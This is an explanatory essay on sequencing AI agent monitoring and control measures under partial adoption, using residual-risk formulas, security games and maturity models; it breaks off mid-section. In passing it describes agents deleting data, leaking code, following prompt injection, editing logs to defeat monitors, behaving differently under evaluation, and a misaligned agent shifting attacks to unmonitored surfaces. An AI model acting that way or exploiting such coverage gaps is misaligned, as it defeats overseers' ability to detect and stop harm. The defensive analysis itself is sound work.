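# In what order to adopt AI monitoring and control measures when adoption is partial

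## What is being rolled out, and what counts as partial adoption

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to take actions as well as write text. It calls tools, runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours without human intervention. Organisations that run agents use monitoring to see what the agents are doing and controls to restrict what they can do. They rarely install all of these measures at once. Teams connect their tools at different times, budgets run out, and some programmes never finish. Adoption is partial while some planned measures are missing or cover only some of the activity they should. An organisation can stay in this state for a long time, so it matters whether each unfinished stage is safer than the one before, which depends a good deal on which measures it adopts first.

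A software company might have coding agents that can edit its source code and start jobs on a computing cluster, a shared pool of machines for heavy work. People use the agents through a coding tool in the engineers' editor, an internal web interface open to all staff, and a platform for outside contractors. Each of these is a surface, a distinct route through which people use an AI system or the system can act. The cluster is also a surface, because a job that an agent starts there keeps running after the agent's session ends. An agent could cause harm that nobody intended, such as deleting a dataset to free disk space or pasting private code into a public site while debugging. It might also follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, which is called prompt injection.

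### The measures

Six cyber security agencies from five countries describe most of the available measures in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The simplest is an inventory of every agent, who owns it and what it may access. An inventory becomes outdated as soon as someone connects a new tool, so the agencies recommend periodically comparing it with the agents that are running. They also recommend denying access to any agent not on it.

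Logging keeps a record of prompts, commands, tool calls and results. The record has to be complete and stored where the agents cannot alter it. The agencies illustrate the danger of alterable logs with an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. Agents also produce long, repetitive logs, so a reader can easily miss the few lines that matter.

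An offline monitor reads those records after the action. It is often another language model that scores each session for signs of trouble. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists five places where a company can attach monitors: the hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and its outputs. An offline monitor needs good logs and someone to receive its flags. It is convenient because it slows nobody down.

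Human review can come after a flag or before an action. Either way, the reviewer needs time, enough context to judge, and the authority to stop things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that human review is limited because people cannot keep pace with fast automated decisions and tend to trust an AI system more than it deserves. The cyber agencies add that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions require approval.

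A blocking control stops an action before it takes effect. In the example company, it could be a fixed rule that refuses uploads to outside addresses, or a monitor quick enough to hold a command while checking it. The action must pass through the control, and the control must be right often enough that engineers don't switch it off. Blocking controls differ from offline monitors partly in speed. SecurityBrief New Zealand, covering OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents, noted that lower latency could eventually allow checks before actions are taken.

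A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can work without reaching real systems. It must have no way out, and the agent must be able to finish its tasks inside it. An agent that must start real cluster jobs, for example, can't do all of its work in a sandbox. For the remaining work, access limits give the agent only the permissions its task requires. These limits work only if the system checks each permission every time the agent uses it. The agencies warn that if the system checks only once, at start-up, an attacker can exploit a permission that should have lapsed.

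In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks and found that different people use the same terms for different actions. Their category "access management", for instance, covers who may use an AI system, while the limits that matter most in the example company are on what the agent itself can access.

Safety engineers in older industries rank protective measures by reliability. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give the standard order: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. Built-in protection tends to last, while guards can fail or people can defeat them, and people may ignore instructions. In the example, an agent with no password for the production database would roughly rank above one that a rule blocks from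 using its password, and both would rank above one that is told to stay away. Ziosi and colleagues question whether the ranking carries over neatly to AI. The closest AI equivalent to inherently safe design is filtering training data, and early evidence suggests that this can keep out complex knowledge, such as in science and engineering, but not simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. The ranking is also based only on strength, so a strong measure may still be a poor first step if it covers one surface out of four.

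### Why detection is not yet reduction

An inventory, logs, a monitor and a reviewer can all work as intended without preventing damage. Suppose one of the company's agents pushes private code to a public site on Friday evening. The log records the upload within a second, and the monitor reads the log at midnight and correctly flags it. The reviewer doesn't see the flag until Monday. By then strangers have copied the code, so the monitor has not protected the company against that upload.

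Ziosi and colleagues write that monitoring "primarily supports detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction". Its value depends on whether a signal reliably leads to a timely intervention, such as human review, a restriction of access or a rollback. Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", so a flag that nobody acts on does not count as one.

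Monitoring can still help when it detects a harm only after the fact. Some harms repeat or build up slowly, so flagging one instance can prevent later ones. Logs also let a company work out what happened, and the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts investigation after incidents as part of oversight, alongside audits before deployment and monitoring during use. Contractors may take more care if they know that someone reads the logs, though it is much less clear whether an agent would. But most of these benefits depend on someone changing something in response, which often doesn't happen. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible corrective action.

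### Four ways to be partial

A company can monitor some of the surfaces its AI agents work on and leave out others. For example, the monitor might cover every session in the engineers' coding tool but none on the contractor platform, or capture the command that starts a cluster job but not what the job then does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make the general point that an agent acts largely through tools, which may run outside the monitoring boundary.

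Partial adoption can leave out some kinds of measure. For example, every surface may have logs and an offline monitor, which makes adoption look nearly complete on a dashboard. But nothing on any surface can stop an action, and no one has the authority to suspend an agent at night.

Monitoring can be partial because the monitor reads only a sample of sessions. If it reads a random tenth of them, a disaster that takes a single session has a nine in ten chance of passing unread. If a bad habit shows up in twenty sessions, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Sampling can therefore show reasonably well how agents generally behave, but it is unlikely to catch a single disastrous session.

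It can also read the flags too late, as with the Friday upload. How quickly someone must respond depends on the harm. Deleting a dataset takes seconds, while a slow leak of documents may leave days to respond. The relevant measure is timely response, the chance that someone acts on a flagged case before the harm is done.

These gaps are different from flaws in the measure itself. A monitor that reads every session on every surface but misses a third of the harmful ones has full coverage and a recall of two thirds. Recall is the share of harmful cases a monitor flags among those it reads. Raising it here would take a better monitor, since the rollout is already complete.

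Coverage is the share of activity that a measure reaches, and a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing which activity was counted. Suppose the company's agents run 10,000 sessions a week, 9,800 in the coding tool and 200 on the contractor platform, and the monitor reads only the coding tool. It covers 98 per cent of sessions but only half of the two surfaces. If contractors' agents start most of the large cluster jobs, coverage of the activity that could do the most damage may be lower still. Readers also need to know what was counted in the figures that real AI developers publish. A company without an inventory can't establish this even for its own figures, because any percentage it computes leaves out the agents it does not know about.

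### The stage-by-stage test

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with the measures in place. Formal models calculate it from coverage, recall and timely response. R₀ is the residual risk before a rollout begins, R₁ is the risk after its first stage, and Rₙ is the risk when the programme is complete. A safety programme is usually judged by whether Rₙ is lower than R₀. The test for an order of adoption is stricter because it requires each Rₖ to be lower than Rₖ₋₁, with every stage judged as if the rollout stopped there.

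A programme that makes a company safer once complete can leave it less safe partway through. Suppose the example company plans to introduce an offline monitor in spring and a blocking control in autumn. In spring, managers feel reassured by the monitor and drop the rule that an engineer must approve each cluster job. By winter the company may well be safer than it was at the start. But between spring and autumn, agents start jobs that no one has approved and nothing can stop, and this continues if the company cuts the autumn budget.

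The test should compare the company's risk after a new stage with the risk it would have faced on the same date without that stage. Agents grow more capable and staff use them more each month, so total harm may rise even while a measure helps. The comparison should include changes that the stage itself causes. One such change is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels protected. Dropping the approvals was an example. Another is displacement, in which harmful activity moves from a protected surface to an unprotected one.

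The test also applies to total risk, so a stage may raise the risk on one surface if it lowers risk elsewhere by more. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established rule of this type, "globally at least equivalent", but report that AI developers' frameworks mostly don't specify how to add up different kinds of risk, so in practice the company will have to estimate the total.

A rollout can pass the stage-by-stage test by lowering risk at every step and still never reach an acceptable level. The risk management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review call for a fresh assessment after each mitigation and, where the risk is still unacceptable, for further measures or a halt. The company can also hold back the agents themselves. The cyber agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, with access and autonomy increasing as experience accumulates. These phases govern what the agents may do and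 are separate from the stages in which safeguards are introduced. A company that grants each new permission only once the matching safeguard works faces much less risk if the safeguard rollout stops halfway.

Under a strict reading, neither an inventory nor logging passes the test on its own, since neither prevents anything. That seems like the right standard, and both can still be part of a stage that passes. The stage should pair the record with an action that depends on it, such as blocking every agent that the company's inventory does not list.

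### What defence in depth assumes

The standard answer to weak individual safeguards is defence in depth, which Bengio and colleagues define in the 2026 report as multiple independent and overlapping layers, so that if one fails the others still work. They compare this to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut infections substantially although none is fully effective. They draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

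How much a second layer adds depends on whether the layers are independent. If two layers each miss one harmful action in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same actions, one in ten still gets through, and the second layer adds nothing. Bengio and colleagues include independence in the definition but don't measure it for any set of AI safeguards. Their 2025 update gives some reason to doubt that safeguards are independent, since it reports research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers.

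In the example company, the offline monitor and the human reviewer both depend on the log. An agent that can edit the log, or a cluster job that never writes to it, defeats both layers at once. A limit on access does not depend on the log, so it adds a more independent layer than a second monitor that reads the same records.

The other condition is that the measures overlap, and partial adoption tends to break it. If a company puts a monitor on its coding tool and a sandbox on its contractor platform, an agent on either surface faces only one of the two measures, with no backup if that measure fails.

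### Why most of the older evidence comes from security

Companies have run agents with this much freedom for only a short time, and few publish what they installed or when. Bengio and colleagues list the real-world robustness of safeguards among the gaps in the evidence. Software and computer security have a much longer record of organisations adopting protective practices piecemeal, assessing their own progress and suffering breaches. The measures are also largely the same. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems", exposed to many of the same threats, and advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing security frameworks. But the same agencies warn that rules designed for human actors don't always carry over to autonomous agents, that agents can outpace the people watching them, and that some agents change their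 behaviour under evaluation. The older evidence probably applies best to measures that restrict what any program can access, and less well to monitors that have to judge what an agent is trying to do.

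## What formal models say about partial protection

Formal models let a company compare different orders of adoption, which it can't do by repeating the same rollout. Even models simple enough to work out by hand give reasons to doubt some orders that sound sensible.

### The residual-risk formula

The simplest model follows a harmful action past the safeguards. The company prevents the harm only if the monitor reaches the surface where the action happens, the monitor flags the action, and someone acts on the flag in time. Multiplying those chances gives the share of harm prevented, and whatever is left is residual risk:

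residual risk = activity × harm rate × (1 − coverage × recall × timely response)

Activity is how much the agents do, for instance the number of sessions a week. The harm rate is the expected harm per session with no safeguards.

Suppose the example company's monitor covers 80 per cent of activity and flags 90 per cent of the harmful cases it reads, and someone acts in time on half of those flagged. The company then prevents 36 per cent of the harm (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36). Raising timely response from 50 to 90 per cent, perhaps by paying for a night shift, would lift prevention to 64.8 per cent. The engineers who built the monitor will probably want to improve its recall instead. Raising recall from 90 to 99 per cent would take a lot of work, since the monitor could miss only one harmful case in a hundred instead of one in ten, and it would lift prevention only to 39.6 per cent.

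The share of harm prevented is the product of coverage, recall and the rate of timely response, so it can never be larger than the smallest of the three. If people act in time on only half the flagged cases, even perfect coverage and recall would prevent only 50 per cent of the harm. At the starting values, one more percentage point of timely response prevents 0.72 points of harm, compared with 0.45 for coverage and 0.40 for recall. The company should therefore spend on the smallest factor first, unless that factor is much more expensive to improve.

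In practice, timely response may well be the smallest factor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at the AI developer Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Automated filters and AI summaries help select what people read. If the 50 were instead chosen at random and human review were the only response, any given flag would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person, and the formula would put prevention near zero whatever the recall. The true figure could be far higher, but calculating it would require knowing how many harmful cases the filters discard.

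### What the multiplication assumes

The formula is exact if the company weights cases by the harm they would do and measures each factor only among the cases that reach that step. Companies are more likely to use averages, taking coverage from session counts, recall from a test set, and response times from the review queue. Multiplying those averages is valid only if the factors are independent of one another and of how harmful a case is. In particular, the most harmful cases must be no more likely than others to occur on an unmonitored surface, no harder to flag, and no quicker to do their damage.

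That assumption can be badly wrong. The company's monitor reads 9,800 of 10,000 weekly sessions and none of the 200 on the contractor platform. With recall at 0.9 and timely response at 0.5, it would prevent 44 per cent of harm if every session carried equal potential harm, but only 22.5 per cent if the contractor sessions carried half the total.

Changing one factor can also change another. The easiest way to raise recall is often to make the monitor flag more readily, which sends more false alarms to the same reviewers. If recall rises from 0.9 to 0.99 but the longer queue cuts timely response from 0.5 to 0.25, prevention in the original example falls from 36 per cent to 19.8 per cent, even though the monitor's test results show an improvement.

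Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, model an AI system that moves between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic, with a rate for each move. They calculate the chance that it reaches catastrophe within a set time. They define the effectiveness of a set of controls, K, as that chance without the controls divided by the chance with them. Preventing 36 per cent of harm corresponds to a K of 1/0.64, or about 1.56. If a failure never passes through the part of the system that the controls cover, K is 1 for that failure, the same as with zero coverage. Karim and colleagues multiply the effects of several controls only when those effects are roughly separable, and otherwise model the controls jointly to avoid counting the same benefit twice.

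The same caution applies to a second layer of protection. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Suppose the company's monitoring prevents 36 per cent of harm, and the company adds an access limit that would prevent 50 per cent on its own. If the two work independently, 32 per cent of the harm remains (0.64 × 0.5). If the access limit already stops everything the monitoring would have stopped, 50 per cent remains. If they stop entirely different harms, 14 per cent remains. Knowing how much harm each measure prevents on its own therefore does not tell the company where between 14 and 50 per cent the remaining harm will fall.

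Evidence from software suggests that failures tend to overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who found the same pattern across twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. Taking the majority answer of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. More varied programs did better but still fell far short of independence. These programs were doing tasks rather than monitoring them, but a company that uses the same model as agent and monitor should probably expect some shared blind spots. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no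 single safety technique is dependable enough, so the company can't avoid the problem by relying on one excellent safeguard either.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) shows that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because people free-ride on one another. Suppose one reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad cluster jobs. If the company adds a second reviewer and each assumes that the other is checking carefully, each might catch only 60 per cent. Even if their misses are independent, 16 per cent of bad jobs now get past both, up from 10 per cent.

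### Complements and the second best

If any factor in the product is zero, the whole product is zero. A perfect monitor therefore prevents nothing if nobody reads its flags, and the same is true of a round-the-clock response team with no monitor to alert it.

The factors in the formula are what economists call complements. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, define activities as complements if doing more of some of them increases the returns to doing more of the rest. With coverage at 0.8, raising recall from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents an extra 3.2 per cent of harm if timely response is at 0.1, and an extra 28.8 per cent if it is at 0.9.

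This affects the order of adoption. Suppose half the potential harm is on the coding tool and half on the contractor platform. If the company monitors both this year but waits until next year to hire people to respond, it prevents no harm this year. It could instead monitor only the coding tool and hire people this year to handle those flags, although this plan would look worse on a coverage dashboard. With recall and timely response both at 0.9, it would prevent 40.5 per cent of the harm.

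Two layers that stop the same harm are substitutes, meaning each removes less harm when the other is present. In the independent case above, the access limit would remove 50 points of harm alone but removes only 32 when added to the monitoring. A company can add substitutes one at a time, starting with the one that removes the most harm by itself, but it should install complements together.

Milgrom and Roberts tried to explain why importing single elements of Japanese business practice into other countries had so often failed. They concluded that adopting only some features of a better system "may actually worsen performance", and added that early setbacks can lead people to abandon a reform that would have worked once complete. In the formula, by contrast, a measure without its complements is worthless but never harmful, because the share of harm prevented can't fall below zero. An unfinished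 stage can raise risk only if something outside the formula changes. For example, the new measure might take money or attention from something that was preventing harm, or it might change how people behave.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when an economy can't meet all the conditions for an optimum, meeting one more of them may make things better or worse. This result, known as the theory of the second best, is about maximising functions in general, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it well beyond economics. In a safety rollout, it means that a rule that is right for the finished programme can be wrong halfway through. Once the example company has a blocking control, engineers probably shouldn't have to approve every cluster job by hand. If the company drops the approvals in spring, as in the earlier example, it applies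 that rule before the control exists.

In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey (2017) rejects the view that the theorem is a reason to do nothing until the best possible partial plan has been worked out. He calls the result purely negative because it warns against using the rules for an ideal economy as piecemeal guides but leaves open how to proceed. He also argues, under assumptions about the shape of the welfare function, that policymakers who can't tell which direction is an improvement should expect any change to make things worse. By analogy, the company should keep the approvals while it doesn't know what the monitor catches.

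The worry is weaker for measures that only add protection. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the best achievable state is also the achievable state closest to the ideal, provided that more of each intrinsically good feature is always better. Safeguards are good only for what they prevent, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them. Still, raising coverage, recall or timely response never increases harm if nothing else changes. Steps that remove an old safeguard need more care and should come last.

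### How much extra risk-taking cancels the gain

People who feel protected may run more agents or give them riskier work, which is called risk compensation. Let p be the share of harm prevented and g the growth in activity that the new measure causes. Residual risk is then (1 + g) × (1 − p) times what it was before, so the benefit disappears when g reaches p / (1 − p). If the measure prevents 36 per cent of harm, about 56 per cent more activity (0.36 / 0.64) cancels the benefit.

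| Coverage | Recall | Timely response | Harm prevented | Extra activity that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 39.6% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 184% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

More sessions and more risk per session can together erase the gain. If the company runs 25 per cent more sessions, and each is 25 per cent riskier because engineers have granted broader permissions, the combined increase is 56 per cent, which is enough to cancel the gain even though neither change would look reckless to the people making it.

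Overestimating the protection makes this worse. Suppose managers multiply coverage by recall, forget about response and conclude that they are preventing 72 per cent of harm. They would then think they could run about 3.6 times as much agent work at the old level of risk. If they do, harm more than doubles, because they are preventing only 36 per cent.

The calculation gives only the size of reaction that would cancel the measure's benefit, and experiments are needed to find out whether people react this way. Growth that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the measure. But if a weak early measure prevents 10 per cent of harm, about 11 per cent more activity is enough to cancel it, so it makes sense for the company to hold permissions and volume steady until it has measured how much harm a new stage prevents.

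### Accidents, adversaries and displacement

The order in which a company protects surfaces matters, as well as the order in which it adopts measures. Suppose the possible harm is 10 units on the coding tool, 5 on the contractor platform and 1 on the internal web interface. The company has one unit of coverage, which can protect one surface all of the time or be split among several, protecting each for part of the time. Coverage prevents all harm on a surface while it is in place.

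If the harm is accidental, the company should expect 16 units of it without protection, and covering one surface does not shift harm to the others. Covering the coding tool removes 10 units, more than any other use of the coverage.

An adversary instead chooses which surface to attack. The adversary could be an outsider using prompt injection, a malicious employee, or a misaligned agent, which Pistillo and colleagues treat as a new form of insider risk. Without protection, the adversary uses the coding tool and does 10 units of harm. Once the company covers the coding tool, the adversary moves to the contractor platform and does 5. British banks saw similar displacement after they introduced chip-based checks in shops and at cash machines. Criminals kept cloning cards and withdrew the money from foreign machines that lacked the checks, while losses from purchases made without the card present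 rose well above forecasts.

The company can do better against an adversary by dividing its coverage unpredictably, with two thirds going to the coding tool and one third to the contractor platform. An attack then has a one in three chance of succeeding on the coding tool and a two in three chance on the contractor platform, and the expected harm is 3.33 units in either case. However, this split removes only 8.33 units of accidental harm.

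| Use of one unit of coverage | Accidental harm removed, out of 16 | Expected harm from an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| All on the coding tool | 10 | 5 |
| One third on each surface | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| Two thirds coding tool, one third contractor platform | 8.33 | 3.33 |

Spreading coverage evenly, which may sound like the cautious choice, does worse than concentrating it on the coding tool against accidents and adversaries alike.

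The method comes from research on security games, which deals with problems such as assigning air marshals to flights. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) models a defender who first commits to a probability of covering each target, and an attacker who studies those probabilities before choosing where to strike. One of the paper's algorithms starts with the most attractive target and adds coverage until that target is no more attractive than the next one. It then adds coverage to both, keeping them equally attractive to the attacker, and brings in further targets while enough coverage remains.

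In the example, half a unit of coverage lowers the value of an attack on the coding tool from 10 to 5, the same as for the contractor platform. Lowering both to 1, the value of an attack on the web interface, would take 1.7 units in total, and the company has only one. It therefore splits the remaining half unit so that the two stay equal, with one sixth of a unit going to the coding tool and one third to the contractor platform. An attack on either is then worth 3.33. The web interface gets no coverage because an attack there is worth less than that.

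Most companies face both accidents and adversaries. Suppose accidents would cause 16 units of harm a year without protection. Covering only the coding tool leaves 6 units of accidental harm plus 5 for each attack. The unpredictable split leaves 7.67 units plus 3.33 for each attack. The totals are equal, at 11 units, when the company expects one attack a year. Covering only the coding tool is better if it expects fewer attacks, and the split is better if it expects more. The right order therefore depends on how much of the danger the company thinks comes from adversaries.

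The split also works only if the adversary doesn't know which sessions the company is covering today, though it may know the probabilities. That suits reviewers, or a monitor that can switch between surfaces at random, but not a sandbox that takes months to build on one surface. An adversary who can see where the sandbox is will go elsewhere.

So far the adversary's gain has equalled the company's loss, so covering a surface could never increase the loss from an attack. Kiekintveld and colleagues allow the two to differ, which means that displacing an attack can increase the loss. For example, a thief of computing time might prefer the coding tool, where the company would lose 4 units, to the contractor platform, where the same theft would also disrupt clients' work and the company would lose 8. Covering only the coding tool would move the theft to the platform and double the loss, so that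 stage fails the test even though the control on the coding tool works perfectly.

### Weakest links

The surfaces in that example led to different amounts of harm. If three surfaces all lead to the same source code, a thief can take everything through any one of them. Covering one or two then doesn't stop a thief who can see which is still open, so the benefit comes only when the last one is covered. Unpredictable coverage still helps a little, since giving each of three equally valuable surfaces a third of the coverage stops one attack in three.

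Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, modelled how individual contributions combine into protection for a whole community. Everyone gets the level of protection set by the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and by the largest under the best-shot rule. His example of a weakest link was a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a section of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so raising any other section gives no extra protection.

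Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied these rules to the people who build and run computer systems, and added the case in which reliability depends on everyone's total effort. In that case, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does the work and the others free-ride, whereas in a weakest-link system the person with the least to gain relative to cost sets the level for everyone. So if people's costs differ, adding more people tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable. In the example company, the team running the contractor platform may have little reason to care about another department's source code. Varian finds that making people pay for failures isn't generally enough in a weakest-link system, but that a standard of due care, with liability for falling below it, can work. The nearest equivalent inside a company is a minimum set of safeguards that every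 surface must have before agents can use it.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out a flaw in the island example. An inhabitant can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side that faces their neighbour. This longer dyke costs more, but the neighbour's low dyke no longer matters. A company can do something similar by cutting the contractor platform off from the source code and the cluster. The platform may remain badly protected, but it no longer provides a way into them.

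Temporarily closing a surface can reduce harm more than any way of dividing the coverage. In the example with surfaces worth 10, 5 and 1, if the company covers the coding tool and switches off agents on the contractor platform until it can protect that too, the remaining harm is 1 unit, whether from accidents or from an adversary. However, the company loses the contractors' agent work in the meantime. The result also depends on the contractors not moving to the internal web interface, which would make that surface worth much more than 1.

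### Waiting to see where attacks fall

All of these calculations assume that the company knows roughly what each surface is worth to an attacker. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's iterated weakest link model drops that assumption. In each round, the defender decides which of several possible threats, if any, to protect against. The attacker knows what each attack would cost and uses the cheapest. The defender is unsure of these costs, and may spend money in advance on weak points that nobody would have attacked. After an attack, the defender learns which point was weakest and can fix it. Under some conditions, it is therefore rational to wait.

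Suppose a company has ten possible weak points, each costing 1 unit to protect, and can't tell which one an attacker will use. Protecting all ten costs 10 units. If the company instead waits for the attack and then repairs that weak point, it bears the damage plus 1 unit for the repair, so waiting is cheaper if the attack does less than 9 units of damage. If the attacker moves to another weak point after each repair and succeeds three times before giving up, waiting is cheaper only if each attack does less than about 2.3 units of damage.

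Waiting also works only if the company notices the attack. If an agent leaks documents through a surface with no logs, the company learns nothing from the loss and suffers it again in the next round. This is a reason to adopt logging early, even where there is no money yet for protection.

The company may be able to find its weak points without suffering an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to include early security engineering, which reduces the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and makes attacks more expensive. Suppose testing would reliably identify the weak point in the ten-point example. Testing is then better than waiting if it costs less than the damage from one attack, and better than protecting everything if it costs less than 9 units.

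The argument for waiting is much weaker when the first harm is irreversible. Suppose an agent could publish the company's private code or delete the only copy of a dataset, at a cost of 1,000 units. Waiting costs 1,001 units if the attack comes, while protecting every weak point in advance costs 10. Protection therefore has the lower expected cost unless the probability of an attack is below about 1 per cent. The lesson from the attack is also worth much less, because the company learns where the dataset was exposed only after losing it.

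An offline monitor doesn't help if the damage takes seconds, because the chance of responding in time to the first case is close to zero, and so is any product that includes it. For these harms, the company needs a blocking control or an access limit in place before the agents start work. It can reasonably wait and fix mistakes that are easy to undo, such as a bad edit to code with a full version history. If it can't protect all ten weak points against an irreversible loss, it may still be able to remove the one permission that all ten attacks would need.

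## How CMMI, SAMM and BSIMM decide what comes first

Few companies will model their own risks before deciding which safeguard to install first. Most would rather follow a published order, such as one of the maturity models used in software engineering. A maturity model is a graded list of practices that an organisation uses to score itself and choose what to do next. CMMI covers how an organisation runs its general work, while SAMM and BSIMM cover software security. All three sort practices into numbered levels. A practice comes late in CMMI if it depends on earlier ones, in SAMM if it is harder, and in BSIMM if few firms do it. None of them sorts practices by how much harm they prevent.

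### CMMI: why not to skip a level

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the original Capability Maturity Model with funding from the US Department of Defense, which wanted a way to judge its software contractors. Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) replaced it in 2000. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, now owns CMMI and released version 3.0 in 2023.

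CMMI has five main levels. The right-hand column below applies them to the example company.

| Level | What the organisation does | At the example company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Results depend on individual effort | One engineer reads agent logs when she has time |
| 2. Managed | Each team plans and tracks its own work | The coding-tool team reviews flags daily, by its own rules |
| 3. Defined | Teams adapt a shared standard process | Every surface uses the same definition of a flag and the same response procedure |
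| 4. Quantitatively managed | Managers use statistics to control the process | The company knows its normal range of response times and investigates departures from it |
| 5. Optimizing | The organisation uses its measurements to improve the process | The company finds out why some responses are slow, changes the procedure and checks the effect |

The case against skipping a level is clearest between levels 3 and 4, because a process has to be defined before anyone can usefully measure it. Suppose the coding-tool team counts every suspicious command as a flag, while the contractor-platform team counts only cases that a person has confirmed. The combined total means very little, and a sudden rise may only reflect a change in how one team counts. A similar argument applies at lower levels, where teams that can't yet keep to their own plans will probably abandon a company-wide standard process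 at the first tight deadline.

This dependency is real, but it doesn't apply to every safeguard. The company can take away an agent's password for the production database without a standard process or any statistics. CMMI's reasoning is a good guide to when to start measuring, but it is little help in deciding whether an access limit should wait.

Earlier versions of CMMI offered two ways to use the model. In one, the staged representation, the whole organisation received a single level and had to satisfy everything at that level and below. Version 1.3 of CMMI for Development, released in 2010, had 22 process areas, such as project planning and configuration management. Seven belonged to level 2, eleven to level 3, and two each to levels 4 and 5. A company that satisfied six of the seven at level 2 was still at level 1.

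In the continuous representation, the organisation picks the process areas that matter most to it and gets a separate capability level for each. It might bring one area to level 3 and leave another at level 1. CMMI 2.0 dropped the names "staged" and "continuous" in 2018, but organisations can still seek either kind of rating.

Staged ratings and continuous profiles both have drawbacks for a company that may never finish its rollout. A staged rating discourages the company from adopting one of two complementary practices without the other, but it gives no credit for a single urgent fix. A continuous profile lets the company start with its worst problem and shows where the gaps are, but the company has to work out for itself which practices need each other. Whether higher levels bring fewer defects is a separate question that requires outcome studies.

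### SAMM: from easier to harder

Volunteers maintain the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) at OWASP, an open community that publishes free tools and guidance on application security. Pravir Chandra wrote the original version, which OWASP SAMM dates to 2009. The team later released version 2 to the public (OWASP SAMM, 2020), which it designed to change through small updates.

SAMM divides software development into five business functions: governance, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each has three security practices, for a total of fifteen. Each practice has two streams, and each stream has one activity at each of three levels. An assessment therefore has 90 questions.

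The order comes from the people who wrote the model. In OWASP SAMM's *SAMM v2 community launch!* (2019), the project team explains that it designed the activities in each stream "in order of increasing difficulty". The stream on software dependencies, the outside components that a program is built from, is a good example. Level 1 asks whether the organisation knows its dependencies, level 2 whether it handles the risk they bring, and level 3 whether it prevents builds that contain vulnerable ones. (A build turns source code into a working program.)

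That sequence starts with an inventory and ends with a blocking control. An organisation that stops after level 1 has only a list, which fails the stage-by-stage test unless the organisation also acts on the list, for instance by refusing the few components already known to be dangerous.

Difficulty is also an unreliable basis for ordering measures. OWASP SAMM's first benchmark report, which compares scores across organisations, found many of them reluctant to stop a build over a vulnerability. The report describes this step as technically easy once security tools are part of the build system. It suggests that organisations hesitate because replacing one vulnerable component can force a series of other changes. Similarly, the example company might need only an afternoon to write a rule that refuses risky cluster jobs, but months to deal with the engineers whose jobs no longer run.

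SAMM is prescriptive, meaning it recommends what an organisation should do to reach the next level. OWASP SAMM's *Step 3* tells organisations to set a target for each practice according to their own risks, to respect dependencies between activities, and to expect more activities from the lower levels than from the higher ones. SAMM therefore gives an order within each stream but leaves the organisation to decide which of the thirty streams to start with, which is often the more important decision.

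The scoring doesn't strictly enforce the order within a stream either. Before version 1.5, an organisation's base score in a practice stayed at the highest level it had completed. OWASP (2017) changed this to give credit for all related work. The current formula adds up the scores for the three activities in each stream, so an organisation with full marks for levels 2 and 3 and nothing for level 1 scores 2, the same as one with full marks for levels 1 and 2. The change rewards useful work done out of order, but readers can no longer tell from the total whether the level 1 activities are in place.

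### A high score without the most dangerous application

Most SAMM questions are about how much of the organisation's software an activity covers. Under OWASP SAMM's *SAMM Scoring*, an activity earns nothing if the organisation doesn't do it, a quarter of a point if it covers some of the software, half a point if it covers half, and a full point if it covers most.

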